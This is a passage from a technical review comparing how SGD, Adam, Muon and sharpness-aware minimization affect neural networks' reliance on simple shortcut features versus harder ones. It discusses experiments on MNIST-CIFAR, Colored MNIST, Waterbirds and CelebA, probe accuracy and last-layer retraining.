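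Redundancy can't explain the coloured-patch result, because those data had no contradicting examples either. The stopping rules are also similar, with final losses of 0.01 and 0.005. The features differ more, because seven-band slabs need six cuts, whereas even a linear classifier could make some use of the digits.

The random rotation of the slab data may also matter, because it leaves no first-layer weight that acts on the complex feature alone. For a random rotation in many dimensions, a sign step moves along the two features, on average, in the same 9-to-1 ratio as the gradient, so sign descent gives the complex feature no systematic advantage. Running Adam on the slab data without the rotation, or on the Boolean data with one, would test this explanation directly. The explanation applies less clearly to MNIST-CIFAR, because a convolutional network uses the same first-layer weights on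 both halves of the image.

### Is the difference due to step size?

Learning rates for SGD and Adam aren't directly comparable. The distance SGD moves a weight depends on the size of its gradient, while Adam moves a weight by the learning rate if the gradient is steady, whatever its size. Vasudeva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for SGD on MNIST-CIFAR and 0.0001 for Adam. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one Adam step could move them a combined distance of up to about 0.33. An SGD step of that length would require a gradient of length 330.

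Their SGD rate was also low compared with other studies. Shah and colleagues started at 0.05 on MNIST-CIFAR and used momentum, which lengthens the steps further. Barsbey and colleagues tried no rate below 0.001 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST-CIFAR, and accuracy generally rose with the rate. A better-tuned SGD might therefore close some or all of the 13-point gap in reliance. Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the optimizers unevenly on Waterbirds and CelebA too, trying four settings for Adam but taking those for SGD from earlier work.

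The Boolean data provide the best evidence that the optimizer matters in its own right, because the learning rate was tuned separately for each method. This comparison still doesn't rule out one effect of step size. When gradients fade, SGD's steps shrink with them, but Adam's recover as v, its running average of squared gradients, falls to match. Adam could therefore counteract gradient starvation by continuing to take large steps, without favouring any feature. SGD with a learning rate that rises as the loss falls would be a useful control.

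*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) includes a related control experiment in a linear model trained with squared error. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length made training much faster, but it didn't help the weaker features catch up because the weights followed the same path as before. In that model, helping them catch up requires changing the direction of the updates. Networks with hidden layers can behave differently, as the learning-rate experiments showed.

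In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the optimizer by comparing networks at equal training loss. They replaced the square root in Adam's denominator with a variable power p, so that p = 0 gives SGD with momentum and p = 1/2 gives Adam. At equal loss, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, while changing p still altered how the updates were divided among weights. The second result is partly true by construction, since p sets that division directly. They also measured updates and losses, not reliance on a shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate did affect this reliance among networks that all classified the training data perfectly, so equal training progress doesn't remove every effect of the learning rate.

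On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that a larger p lowered the loss on most examples but could raise it on the hardest ones. If the examples that contradict a shortcut are among the hardest, Adam's rescaling could raise the loss on them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tests in which SGD did better

A much larger comparison favoured SGD. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained over 20,000 models, searching automatically for each optimizer's settings, and tested them on data that differed from the training data. SGD or one of its momentum versions did best on 10 of 12 tasks. Most of these tasks involved a change of style or location rather than a known shortcut, but three are directly relevant.

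On ImageNet photographs with swapped backgrounds, Naganuma and colleagues measured an accuracy of 80.1% for SGD with momentum and 77.9% for Adam. On CivilComments, they got 57.7% for SGD with momentum and 46.8% for Adam, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam did better. The two groups' CivilComments figures for Adam are 23 points apart, nearly as much as the gap Vasudeva and colleagues reported between optimizers. The groups used different language models and may also have scored them differently. Momentum could explain part of the disagreement, since Vasudeva and colleagues' final SGD setting for this task didn't use it, and Naganuma and colleagues got only 51.7% from plain SGD.

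Colored MNIST was an exception in Adam's favour. On test images with misleading colours, a small network scored 73.9% with Adam and 34.2% with SGD and momentum. But Naganuma and colleagues had picked these networks using the test data. When they picked networks by ordinary validation accuracy, every optimizer scored about 10%. They suggest that Adam avoided relying on colour by memorizing the training images and their labels, including the wrong ones, rather than by learning the digits' shapes. RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step, scored 89.3%, above the 85% they give as the limit for a network that had learned the correct rule. This adds to the doubt that the high scores came from learning shapes. With a larger network, Adam had no advantage even when they used the test data to choose.

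Tuning can also make Adam nearly equivalent to SGD with momentum, because the denominator of Adam's update is almost constant when ε is much larger than √v. An unlimited search over Adam's settings could therefore never do worse than SGD, so Naganuma and colleagues limited ε to keep the two optimizers distinct.

Dragutinović and colleagues showed most directly how the data can reverse the ranking of SGD and Adam. They trained networks on images of digits with a pixel that revealed the label, using the best of several learning rates for each optimizer. With a pixel of ordinary brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy from the digit than Adam. When 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel, SGD did better if the pixel was dim and Adam did better if it was bright.

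They explain this by the order in which features are learned. SGD learns the strongest feature first, so it starts with the digit when the shortcut pixel is dim and with the pixel when it is bright. Adam treats strong and weak features more equally, which helps when the pixel is bright and hurts when it is dim. The comparison uses each network at its best point in training, which can't be identified without the test images, so it doesn't show which optimizer would give the better final network.

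Results on a task without a shortcut are a similar reason for caution about AdamW. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of a fixed size. After training on several jump sizes, the SGD model could continue sequences with a size it had never seen, but the Adam and AdamW models apparently could not. The SGD model lost this ability when they changed the loss to cross-entropy or added standard transformer components. AdamW did learn the unseen jump when they let the weights begin training a few at a time, but only at some learning rates.

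## Does an optimizer that learns features in parallel avoid the shortcut?

Sign descent, the limiting case of Adam, treats strong and weak features equally only if they act on separate weights. Muon, a popular optimizer for training language models that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats them equally even when they share weights. This makes it a cleaner test of whether a network that learns its features at the same speed still relies on a shortcut.

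### How Muon changes a weight update

A layer's weights form a matrix with one row for each output and one column for each input, and the gradient for that layer is a matrix of the same shape. Any matrix is a sum of components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength called a singular value. A large singular value in the gradient means that the loss would fall quickly if the layer strengthened the corresponding link.

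SGD keeps the strengths as they are, so it moves a component with singular value 0.9 nine times as far as one with singular value 0.1. Muon sets every nonzero singular value of the update to one, so it moves both equally far:

new weights = old weights − η × UVᵀ

The average of recent gradients factors as USVᵀ, where U holds the output patterns, V the input patterns and S the singular values. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications because the exact calculation is slow. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, an idealized version that uses the exact UVᵀ and no averaging.

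Rotating the inputs does not affect this equal treatment, because the input patterns rotate with them. But Muon can't equalize two features that drive the same pattern of outputs in a layer, because they belong to one component and Muon leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In a layer with a single output, the gradient has only one component, so Muon changes its length but not its direction.

### Strong and weak components in a linear network

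Dragutinović and colleagues compared gradient descent with spectral gradient descent in two-layer networks that have no activation function. These networks can compute only linear rules, but their training is simple enough to solve exactly. The data consist of components, each pairing an input pattern with an output pattern, and a component's strength s measures how closely the two patterns vary together. For each component, the strength the network has learned so far, σ, starts near zero and ends at s.

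Under gradient descent with squared error and very small steps, σ changes at the rate

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ)

Under gradient descent, early growth is exponential at a rate of 2s, so the learning time is proportional to 1/s. Under spectral gradient descent, the weights in both layers grow at a constant speed, so their product is σ = t² until it reaches s, and the learning time is √s. The table shows σ for components of strength 4 and 1, with gradient descent starting from 0.001.

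| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral, s = 4 | Spectral, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

Gradient descent finishes the stronger component before the weaker one has properly begun. Spectral gradient descent learns both at the same speed and finishes the weaker one first, because it has less far to go. (The time units depend on the learning rate, so the table doesn't show which method is faster overall.)

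Both methods end at the same network here. The order of learning therefore affects the result only if training stops early, or if the network is nonlinear and can converge to different solutions. The theory also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, but a shortcut and a core feature that predict the same label are correlated. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore use the theory as an analogy for their image experiments, not as a proof of what will happen.

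### The pixel experiment

Their main test adds Muon to the comparison of SGD and Adam on images of digits with a pixel that reveals the label. In the basic version, every training image has the pixel, so the data are fully redundant. They trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs in batches of 64, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images with a misleading one.

When the pixel had its default brightness, networks trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer than those trained with Muon. Under SGD, Muon and Adam, accuracy on images without the pixel rose and then fell as the networks came to depend on the pixel, but it peaked lower with Muon and Adam than with SGD. The gap between accuracy on images with and without the pixel also opened earlier in training with Muon than with SGD.

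Dragutinović and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs to check whether the SGD network was just slower to switch from the digit to the pixel. Its accuracy on images with a misleading pixel levelled off instead of continuing to fall, which suggests that its reliance on the digit was not temporary.

Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer at different points in training recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whether the network was trained with SGD or Muon. Accuracy from the digit therefore fell because the pixel gained influence, even though the network still encoded the digit. The two optimizers differed in how much the network relied on each feature, but not in how well it encoded them. On MNIST-CIFAR, by contrast, Adam had improved encoding much more than reliance.

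Brightening the pixel reversed the ranking. At about 3.5 times the default brightness, SGD's peak accuracy on images without the pixel fell below that of the other two optimizers, while Muon's hardly changed. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute Muon's stability to its learning both features together, whichever is dominant.

When 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel, networks trained with each of the three optimizers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on test images without it. A misleading pixel still caused errors, and both Muon and Adam did better relative to SGD as the pixel got brighter. Training on some images without a shortcut can help a network classify images that lack it, but the network may still rely on the shortcut when it is present.

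### Evidence that Muon helps on imbalanced data

*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* reports results more favourable to Muon, mostly on data where the shortcut is strong. In its version of Colored MNIST, the network has to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and the background colour matches the label in 99% of training images. The strongest components of these images encode the colour, and weaker ones encode the digit's shape. Accuracy on images with a misleading colour rose much earlier in training with Muon than with the momentum versions of normalized gradient descent and sign descent.

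On MNIST-CIFAR with 5% contradicting examples, a ResNet-34 trained with Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than one trained with SGD throughout training. Its decoded worst-group accuracy was also higher, so Muon improved the representation of the vehicles rather than just helping the network memorize the exceptions. Adam was behind Muon early on but reached a similar level by the end.

Muon also beat SGD in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. Adam roughly matched Muon on CelebA after enough training and slightly beat it on MultiNLI, so these results don't show that equalizing singular values works better than Adam's simpler rescaling of individual weights.

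Results were similar for rare classes. In a version of CIFAR-10 where five classes had 20 times as many images as the other five, Muon reached about 20% accuracy on the rare classes after one epoch, while the momentum versions of normalized gradient descent and sign descent were below 10%. But when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, Adam did best on the rare classes.

The paper presents Muon as a weaker substitute for giving the rare groups more weight in the loss, with the advantage that it doesn't require knowing which examples belong to those groups. But the researchers chose each optimizer's settings by worst-group or group-balanced accuracy on the shortcut data, which requires group labels. The results therefore don't show how well Muon would do if tuned without those labels.

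### Strength and simplicity

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible if Muon's effect depends on the strength of the shortcut. Colour is a strong component of Colored MNIST, so SGD learns it first and Muon helps the digit catch up. When the shortcut is a faint pixel, which is a weak component, SGD learns the digit first and Muon speeds up learning of the shortcut instead.

In the linear theory, a component's strength depends on how often its pattern occurs and how much it changes the input, not on how simple it is. A single threshold is enough to use any component, so all of them are equally simple when we count linear pieces. In the faint pixel example, one threshold on one pixel identifies a class, while recognizing a digit by its shape takes a more complicated rule, yet SGD favoured the digit. A likely reason is that the digit affects many pixels at once. Hermann and colleagues'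 finding that networks favour larger, more available features is consistent with this explanation.

SGD's preference for strong components therefore leads it to the simple feature only when that feature is also strong. Dragutinović and colleagues write that Muon removes a "simplicity bias", meaning that it no longer builds up a solution one component at a time. Shah and colleagues use the term to mean a preference for rules with fewer linear pieces. An optimizer could remove the first kind of bias without making a network use a feature that requires a rule with more linear pieces.

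### Tasks where parallel learning hurt

Learning components one at a time can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had seven input sources and seven output destinations. Every source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but each number had one correct output vector, whatever the source and destination. Each source and destination had its own layer, and a shared layer connected them. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs.

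Networks trained with SGD and with spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only the SGD network gave correct answers for the 35 pairs left out of training. Its shared layer had about four significant components, as many as the task needs. The shared layer of the network trained with spectral gradient descent had many more.

Every pair adds to the gradient for a solution that serves all of them, so under gradient descent that solution grows much faster than separate solutions for individual pairs. Spectral gradient descent removes this difference in speed, and the random starting weights then influence which solution the network learns. SGD's bias toward strong components helped here because the strongest solution was also the most general one.

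The transformer trained with SGD could continue sequences around a cycle that contained unseen jumps, but those trained with Adam or Muon could not. The Muon model still failed with more weight decay, with a different number of attention heads, and when the jumps were introduced in stages. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects which earlier items to use. In a simpler attention model with 20 heads, trained on a task that needed two, gradient descent activated only two heads, while Muon activated all 20.

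SGD's advantage on the cycle task also disappeared with smaller attention heads, as it did with the changes of loss and architecture already mentioned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SGD would generalize better in an ordinary language model.

Results from fine-tuning language models add to the concern about memorization. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), Muon reached the lowest training loss, but it memorized corrupted examples earlier and more completely than AdamW or SGD and was less accurate on clean ones. The paper hypothesizes that Muon starts to memorize before the model has fully learned the patterns in the data. On shortcut data, early memorization could lead a network to fit the examples that contradict the shortcut individually instead of learning the core feature, but the experiment with corrupted examples did not test this.

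### Small batches can restore the order

The linear theory uses the gradient over all the data, but most training uses small batches, whose gradients are noisy. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that this noise can make Muon learn strong components first again.

Consider one component that the network has not yet fully learned, and let g = s − σ be the remaining gap. Without noise, spectral gradient descent looks only at the sign of g and takes a full step whether the gap is large or small. Batch noise sometimes reverses the sign, and it does so more often when the gap is small. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ν, the average step is

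erf(g / (√2 ν)) ≈ 0.8 g/ν when g is much smaller than ν

where erf is the error function, which here equals the probability of a step in the right direction minus the probability of a step in the wrong one. For gaps of 4 and 1, the average steps are 1.00 and 0.95 when ν is 0.5, but 0.31 and 0.08 when ν is 10. Large noise thus makes the average step almost proportional to the gap, as it is in gradient descent.

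With large noise and two layers, the equation for σ becomes, after a change in the units of time,

dσ/dt = √σ (s − σ)

A component that starts near zero now takes time proportional to 1/√s to learn, where s is its strength. A component of strength 4 therefore takes about half as long as one of strength 1, compared with about a quarter as long under gradient descent and twice as long under spectral gradient descent without noise.

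The order returns only partly. Near zero, √σ is much larger than σ, so weak components start growing without a long delay. With L layers, the factor √σ becomes σ^(1−1/L), which approaches the σ of two-layer gradient descent as L grows. When Jacobs and Burkholz simulated these equations with two layers, the components grew at the same time but at different speeds. With 20 layers, they grew one after another.

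Batch noise had a stronger effect in actual training than the two-layer equation predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network on 2,000 examples with five components to learn. Muon learned the components in parallel when each step used all the data, but one after another when each step used a single example. This remained true when they added momentum or changed the learning rate. They suggest that the equation understates the effect because it treats the noise as equal in all components, while real batch noise varies between them.

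Noise can also change where training ends. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer network with 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. They used sign descent, which is what spectral gradient descent becomes in that kind of network. With all 40 examples in each step, the network fitted the training data using many irrelevant inputs. With one example per step, or with artificial noise added to the full gradient, it recovered the five that mattered.

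The evidence from larger models is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz trained image transformers on ImageNet with Muon, using batches of 256 to 6,144 images, and measured effective rank, which estimates how many components a weight matrix uses. Effective rank rose with batch size. In the matrix that determines which parts of an image attend to each other, it was about 42% higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 increased the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they raised the learning rate to match.

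Larger batches also meant fewer updates, because Jacobs and Burkholz fixed the amount of training data in the language experiment and the number of epochs in at least some of the image experiments. Part of the difference in rank may come from the number of updates rather than the noise. A low effective rank also does not show that a network avoids a shortcut, since a network that relies only on a shortcut may need very few components.

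Small batches don't always restore the order, either. Muon learned the pixel and the digit at the same time with batches of 64, and spectral gradient descent failed to find the shared rule with batches of 14. The derivation requires noise that is large compared with the gradient, and a small batch doesn't guarantee that. In the shared-rule task, every batch contained one example from each of the 14 training pairs, which would have reduced the noise.

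Batch size could still explain some of Muon's success on shortcut data. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* used all the data at each step on Colored MNIST, and batches of 2,048 on MNIST-CIFAR, 1,024 on CelebA and 512 on MultiNLI. If smaller batches make Muon behave more like SGD, they should reduce its advantage on these data sets but help it rely on the core feature for longer on data with a faint shortcut.

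None of these experiments used the slab data of Shah and colleagues, where the complex feature is much harder than the simple one. The linear theory makes no useful prediction there because a slab with an odd number of bands is symmetric, so its coordinate has no overall correlation with the label and its strength is zero. In a ReLU network, the signal from the slab coordinate nearly cancels, and Muon could amplify the small remainder if it used all the data at each step. With small batches, noise would probably swamp it. Training with Muon on the slab data at several batch sizes would show whether learning features in parallel can overcome a difference in simplicity as well as a difference in strength.

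## Does sharpness-aware minimization make networks use harder features or only encode them?

While Adam and Muon rescale the gradient, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes it at a different point. Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argued that SAM also makes networks learn simple and complex features more evenly. They measured what the networks encode, which doesn't show whether the networks use the complex features.

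### How a SAM step works

SAM first computes the gradient at the current weights w and moves a fixed distance ρ uphill:

w̃ = w + ρ × gradient(w) / length of gradient(w)

It then computes a second gradient at w̃, goes back to w and takes an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient:

new w = w − η × gradient(w̃)

Each SAM step computes two gradients, so it takes about twice as much compute as an SGD step. With ρ = 0, SAM is the same as SGD.

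The uphill move raises the loss by weakening contributions to the right answer and strengthening contributions to the wrong one. Suppose that, on an example of class +1, the last hidden layer outputs 2 for the simple feature and −0.5 for the complex one, which has the wrong sign because the network has learned that feature badly. The final layer multiplies these outputs by 2 and 1 and adds the results, giving a logit of 3.5. The table shows the effect of SAM moving only the final layer, with ρ = 1 and this example as the whole batch.

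| | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer weight on the simple feature | 2 | 1.03 |
| Final-layer weight on the complex feature | 1 | 1.24 |
| Logit | 3.5 | 1.44 |
| Weight on the example's gradient | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| Push on the simple feature | 0.059 | 0.20 |
| Push on the complex feature | 0.029 | 0.24 |

The last two rows show the example's gradient weight multiplied by each final-layer weight. This product determines how strongly the update changes the hidden layers that compute each feature. SAM makes the product about 3 times as large for the simple feature and about 8 times as large for the complex feature.

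The table shows two effects that Springer and colleagues identify. SAM restores some of the gradient weight that an example loses once the simple feature classifies it confidently, which counteracts gradient starvation. It also makes the network take a relatively smaller step on the feature it has already learned well. Neither effect needs contradicting examples, so SAM could in principle help on fully redundant data, where the mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues proposed for large learning rates cannot operate. However, the second effect should weaken as training continues, because SAM's fixed-length perturbation changes the final-layer weights proportionally less as they grow.

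### The linear-and-spiral data

Springer and colleagues tested this on examples made of four numbers. The first two form a linear feature, and the other two place a point on one of two intertwined spiral arms. Winding the spiral more tightly makes it more complex. Either feature alone predicts every label. The network passes the two features separately through the same hidden layers, gets one number for each, and combines them in its final layer. The sign of the spiral's number therefore shows directly how well the network has encoded the spiral.

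Networks classified the data perfectly whether they were trained with SGD or with a version of SAM that perturbs only the final layer. The SGD network encoded the spiral poorly, and with SAM the encoding improved as ρ increased. To separate SAM's two effects, Springer and colleagues modified SGD's gradient to change either the weighting of the examples or the relative step on the two features. Each change alone improved the encoding by a similar amount, and together they matched SAM.

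This is good causal evidence, but only for the artificial network. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers confirmed that SAM spreads gradient weight more evenly across examples. They couldn't check the second effect on these datasets because ordinary networks mix features in every layer.

The spiral experiment also gives a reason to doubt that SAM changes which feature the network uses. As ρ increased, the spiral detector improved, but the ratio between the final layer's actual weights on the two features stayed nearly constant. Only the temporary weights at w̃ shifted towards the spiral. A better detector could still have more influence if its output were larger, but Springer and colleagues did not test this by shuffling either feature.

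### Probe errors on images

The image experiments measured each feature's probe error, which is 100% minus its decoded accuracy. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this error over four runs for the feature labeled "hard."

| Data | Hard feature | SGD | SAM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9 ± 0.93% | 15.1 ± 1.10% | 5.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8 ± 0.99% | 19.7 ± 2.00% | 2.1 |
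| MNIST-CIFAR | Vehicle | 12.7 ± 1.05% | 10.2 ± 0.51% | 2.5 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing | 11.6 ± 1.93% | 10.5 ± 0.36% | 1.1 |

The differences on CelebA and MNIST-CIFAR are clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the difference is about the size of SAM's standard deviation. On FMNIST-MNIST, which pairs digits with pictures of clothing, it is smaller than SGD's standard deviation.

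The largest improvement in the table, on CelebA, is also limited evidence because the feature that SAM encodes better is gender, the usual shortcut on that dataset. Encoding a shortcut better does nothing by itself to stop a classifier from using it. Gender counts as the hard feature because Springer and colleagues call a feature hard if SGD encodes it worse than the other one. By that definition, the hard feature on Waterbirds is the background, which is also the usual shortcut. The networks were trained to predict hair colour on CelebA and bird type on Waterbirds, so it's unsurprising that they encoded those features better.

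SAM also improved the encoding of the easier feature on three of the four data sets. The error for bird type fell from 11.7% to 7.8%, a larger drop than for the background. On FMNIST-MNIST, the error for the digit fell from 5.8% with SGD to 0.3% with SAM, although the SGD error varied widely between runs. Better training overall would explain these two results at least as well as a shift towards encoding the harder feature.

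MNIST-CIFAR is the most relevant case because its data were fully redundant and the vehicle is the more complex feature. SAM raised the accuracy of decoding the vehicle from 87.3% to 89.8%, so the SGD network already encoded the vehicles fairly well. However, the task was to tell airplanes from automobiles, not automobiles from trucks as in the original experiments by Shah and colleagues. Airplanes often appear against the sky, so this pair may be easy to decode even from a network that has learned little about vehicles. Springer and colleagues did not report a baseline from a network trained on the digits alone.

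There is less evidence on whether SAM makes networks use harder features. Barsbey and colleagues found that an adaptive version of SAM reduced reliance on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR less than a high learning rate did, and only on data with contradicting examples. Vasudeva and colleagues found higher decoded accuracy with Adam even where worst-group accuracy stayed near zero, which shows that better encoding need not change predictions. The missing experiment for SAM is to train on fully redundant data, then shuffle or reverse the digit.

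### How much a new last layer can recover

Kirichenko and colleagues also used last-layer retraining as a remedy, to bring encoded but unused features into use. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These networks could have learned the complex feature during pretraining or from the contradicting examples in their training data. The method also needs balanced data, and balancing the data requires knowing what the shortcut is.

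On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the networks' logit for a whole picture was close to the sum of their logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird thus contributed to every prediction, but a misleading background could outweigh it.

Networks trained from scratch on fully redundant data gave mixed results. A small convolutional network trained on digits whose colour always matched the label had a worst-group accuracy of zero, which rose to 77.3% after retraining the last layer. A ResNet-20 trained on images with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9 also started at zero, and the same retraining raised it to about 99%. The 7s and 9s could be decoded with only 92.5% accuracy from a network trained on the top digit alone, so the ResNet-20 had learned something specific about them without using it.

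When the lower half showed an automobile or a truck, decoded accuracy was comparable to the 61.4% from a network trained on digits alone, so there is no sign that the network had learned about the vehicles. Once 1% of the training examples contradicted the digit, decoded accuracy was close to that of a network trained on the vehicles alone. Vasudeva and colleagues decoded only 60.4% from an SGD-trained ResNet-18 with the same share of contradicting examples, perhaps because of their lower learning rate or different architecture.

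Retraining only the last layer can't undo every bias. When texture and shape indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retrained classifiers could do better on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

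### Blocking the directions that detect digits

A different intervention can make a network use the vehicles without any balanced data. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used Adam to train a four-layer fully connected network on fully redundant MNIST-CIFAR. Yunis split each weight matrix into components, as in the analysis of Muon, and recorded the input patterns of the three strongest. Yunis then trained a new network from random weights, and at every step removed the recorded patterns from the weights and gradients of all layers except the last. After training, Yunis added this network's strongest patterns to the list and repeated the process for up to 50 rounds.

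In the first round, the two strongest patterns in the first layer detected digits and contained little signal from the vehicle half of the image. Later networks relied on finer and finer details of the digits. Eventually little usable digit signal remained, and patterns from the vehicle half became prominent.

To measure how much the networks relied on each half of an image, Yunis replaced one half of each test image with the same half of an image from the other class and kept the label. In early rounds, swapping the digit caused almost 100% error, while swapping the vehicle made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused more than 60% error, and swapping the digit mattered much less. The networks still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their error on ordinary validation images rose, as one would expect when they had to depend on the harder half.

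This small network could therefore use the vehicles, even with fully redundant data. But it did so only after Yunis had removed most of the simpler alternative, so the experiment doesn't weaken the view that gradient training leads networks to use the simplest feature available. Yunis also trained networks with Muon, without blocking anything, and they still relied on the digit. Learning components in parallel did not overcome the difference in simplicity, at least on these data.

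Yunis also tested encoding by fitting a linear classifier to the middle layers of five networks together. It recognized the vehicle with 65.1 ± 0.5% accuracy for networks from early rounds and 69.3 ± 3.9% for those from late rounds. The gap is about as large as the variation in the late result, though Yunis treats it as a significant improvement. Yunis notes that both figures are probably inflated because the classifier was nearly as large as the original network.

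In the swap test, the networks went from ignoring the vehicle in early rounds to depending heavily on it in late rounds, while decoded accuracy rose by only about 4 points. A 2.5-point gain in decoded accuracy, such as SAM's on MNIST-CIFAR, is therefore almost no evidence of how much a network relies on a feature.

The blocking method did not work on larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and tested their combined features on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with blocking and 29.8% with independent training. Yunis suspects that larger networks relearn the same features in a different arrangement, which blocking a fixed list of directions can't prevent. Penalizing each new network for representing images the same way as earlier ones raised accuracy to 35.7%, but a similar penalty gave no benefit for language models.

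### What "ignoring" a feature can mean

Trained networks can seem to ignore a complex feature in the same three ways as the invented network. The ResNet-20 trained on automobiles and trucks apparently never learned about the vehicles, while the one trained on 7s and 9s encoded the digits but didn't use them. On Waterbirds, the bird influenced the logits, but a misleading background sometimes outweighed it.

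SAM has been shown to improve how well networks encode harder features. This is most useful to someone who plans to retrain the last layer on balanced data, because a new last layer can help only if the network encodes the feature. Better encoding doesn't establish that the network will make better predictions without that retraining. High decoded accuracy also doesn't contradict the original finding of extreme simplicity bias, which concerned the features networks use.

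### Does SAM's effect on rank contradict this?

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM lowers feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer's outputs. They saw this in convolutional networks, image transformers and networks that match pictures with captions. In a layer halfway through one image transformer, for example, the rank was 412 after standard training and 346 after SAM. This sounds like the opposite of what Springer and colleagues later reported, that SAM gives networks more varied features.

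In a small ReLU network, SAM reduces the rank by deactivating hidden units. Each SAM step includes a term that lowers the input to every active hidden unit in proportion to the unit's output. Some units' inputs end up below zero on every training example, so those units stop contributing. With the largest ρ, only 10 of 100 units were still active on at least one example, and the rank was 4 instead of 19. In larger networks, this effect accounted for only part of the reduction in rank.

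A layer can have a low rank and still encode several features. For example, a layer with one unit for the digit and one for the vehicle would have a rank of 2 and encode both, while a layer with 50 units that respond to different details of the digit could have a rank of 50 and encode nothing about the vehicle. Features from SAM-trained networks transferred well to other data sets despite their lower rank, so those tasks didn't require the lost directions.

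The two accounts are still in some tension. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that SAM can suppress activity that isn't needed to fit the training data, which on fully redundant data includes the activity of a unit that detects vehicles. However, their derivation doesn't predict that SAM would remove this unit, because the downward push also acts on the digit units and is stronger where the output is larger. The derivation also assumes squared error, while Springer and colleagues used the logistic loss. Measuring both rank and the encoding of a redundant feature in the same networks would settle the matter, but neither group did this.

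Low rank doesn't explain why SAM helps, either. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a network that matches pictures with captions and forced its last layer to be low-rank. The network's error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one matching direction and rose from 22.2% to 22.9% in the other, whereas SAM reduced the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

### Two theories with opposite conclusions

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, conclude that SAM strengthens simplicity bias. They ask which solutions an optimizer can stay close to. For gradient descent, the limit is the edge of stability, where the curvature λ reaches 2/η. SAM behaves as if the curvature were

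λ + (ρ/α) λ²

where α stands for the length of the gradient. With η = 0.1 and ρ/α = 0.05, full-batch gradient descent tolerates curvature up to 20, while SAM tolerates only about 12. For training in small batches, Chang and Khanna find that solutions are more stable when many examples share the same directions of curvature. SAM therefore favours rules that apply to many examples over ones that fit each example separately.

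They use "simple" to mean a shared rule as opposed to memorization. Their example of a simple rule is essentially the XOR rule that LaBonte and Muthukumar used as the complex feature. A stronger preference for such a rule could even help a network that would otherwise memorize the examples that contradict a shortcut. The theory also assumes α is constant, although the gradient shrinks to zero as the weights approach a solution.

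Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, reach the opposite conclusion for a simplified attention model trained on linear regression. There, the features are directions in which the inputs vary, with strength λ. (This λ is unrelated to the curvature above.) The model learns the strongest direction first, and its weight v on each direction initially grows at a rate proportional to

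gradient descent: λ²v²

SAM: λ²v² − (2ρ/√3) λ²v

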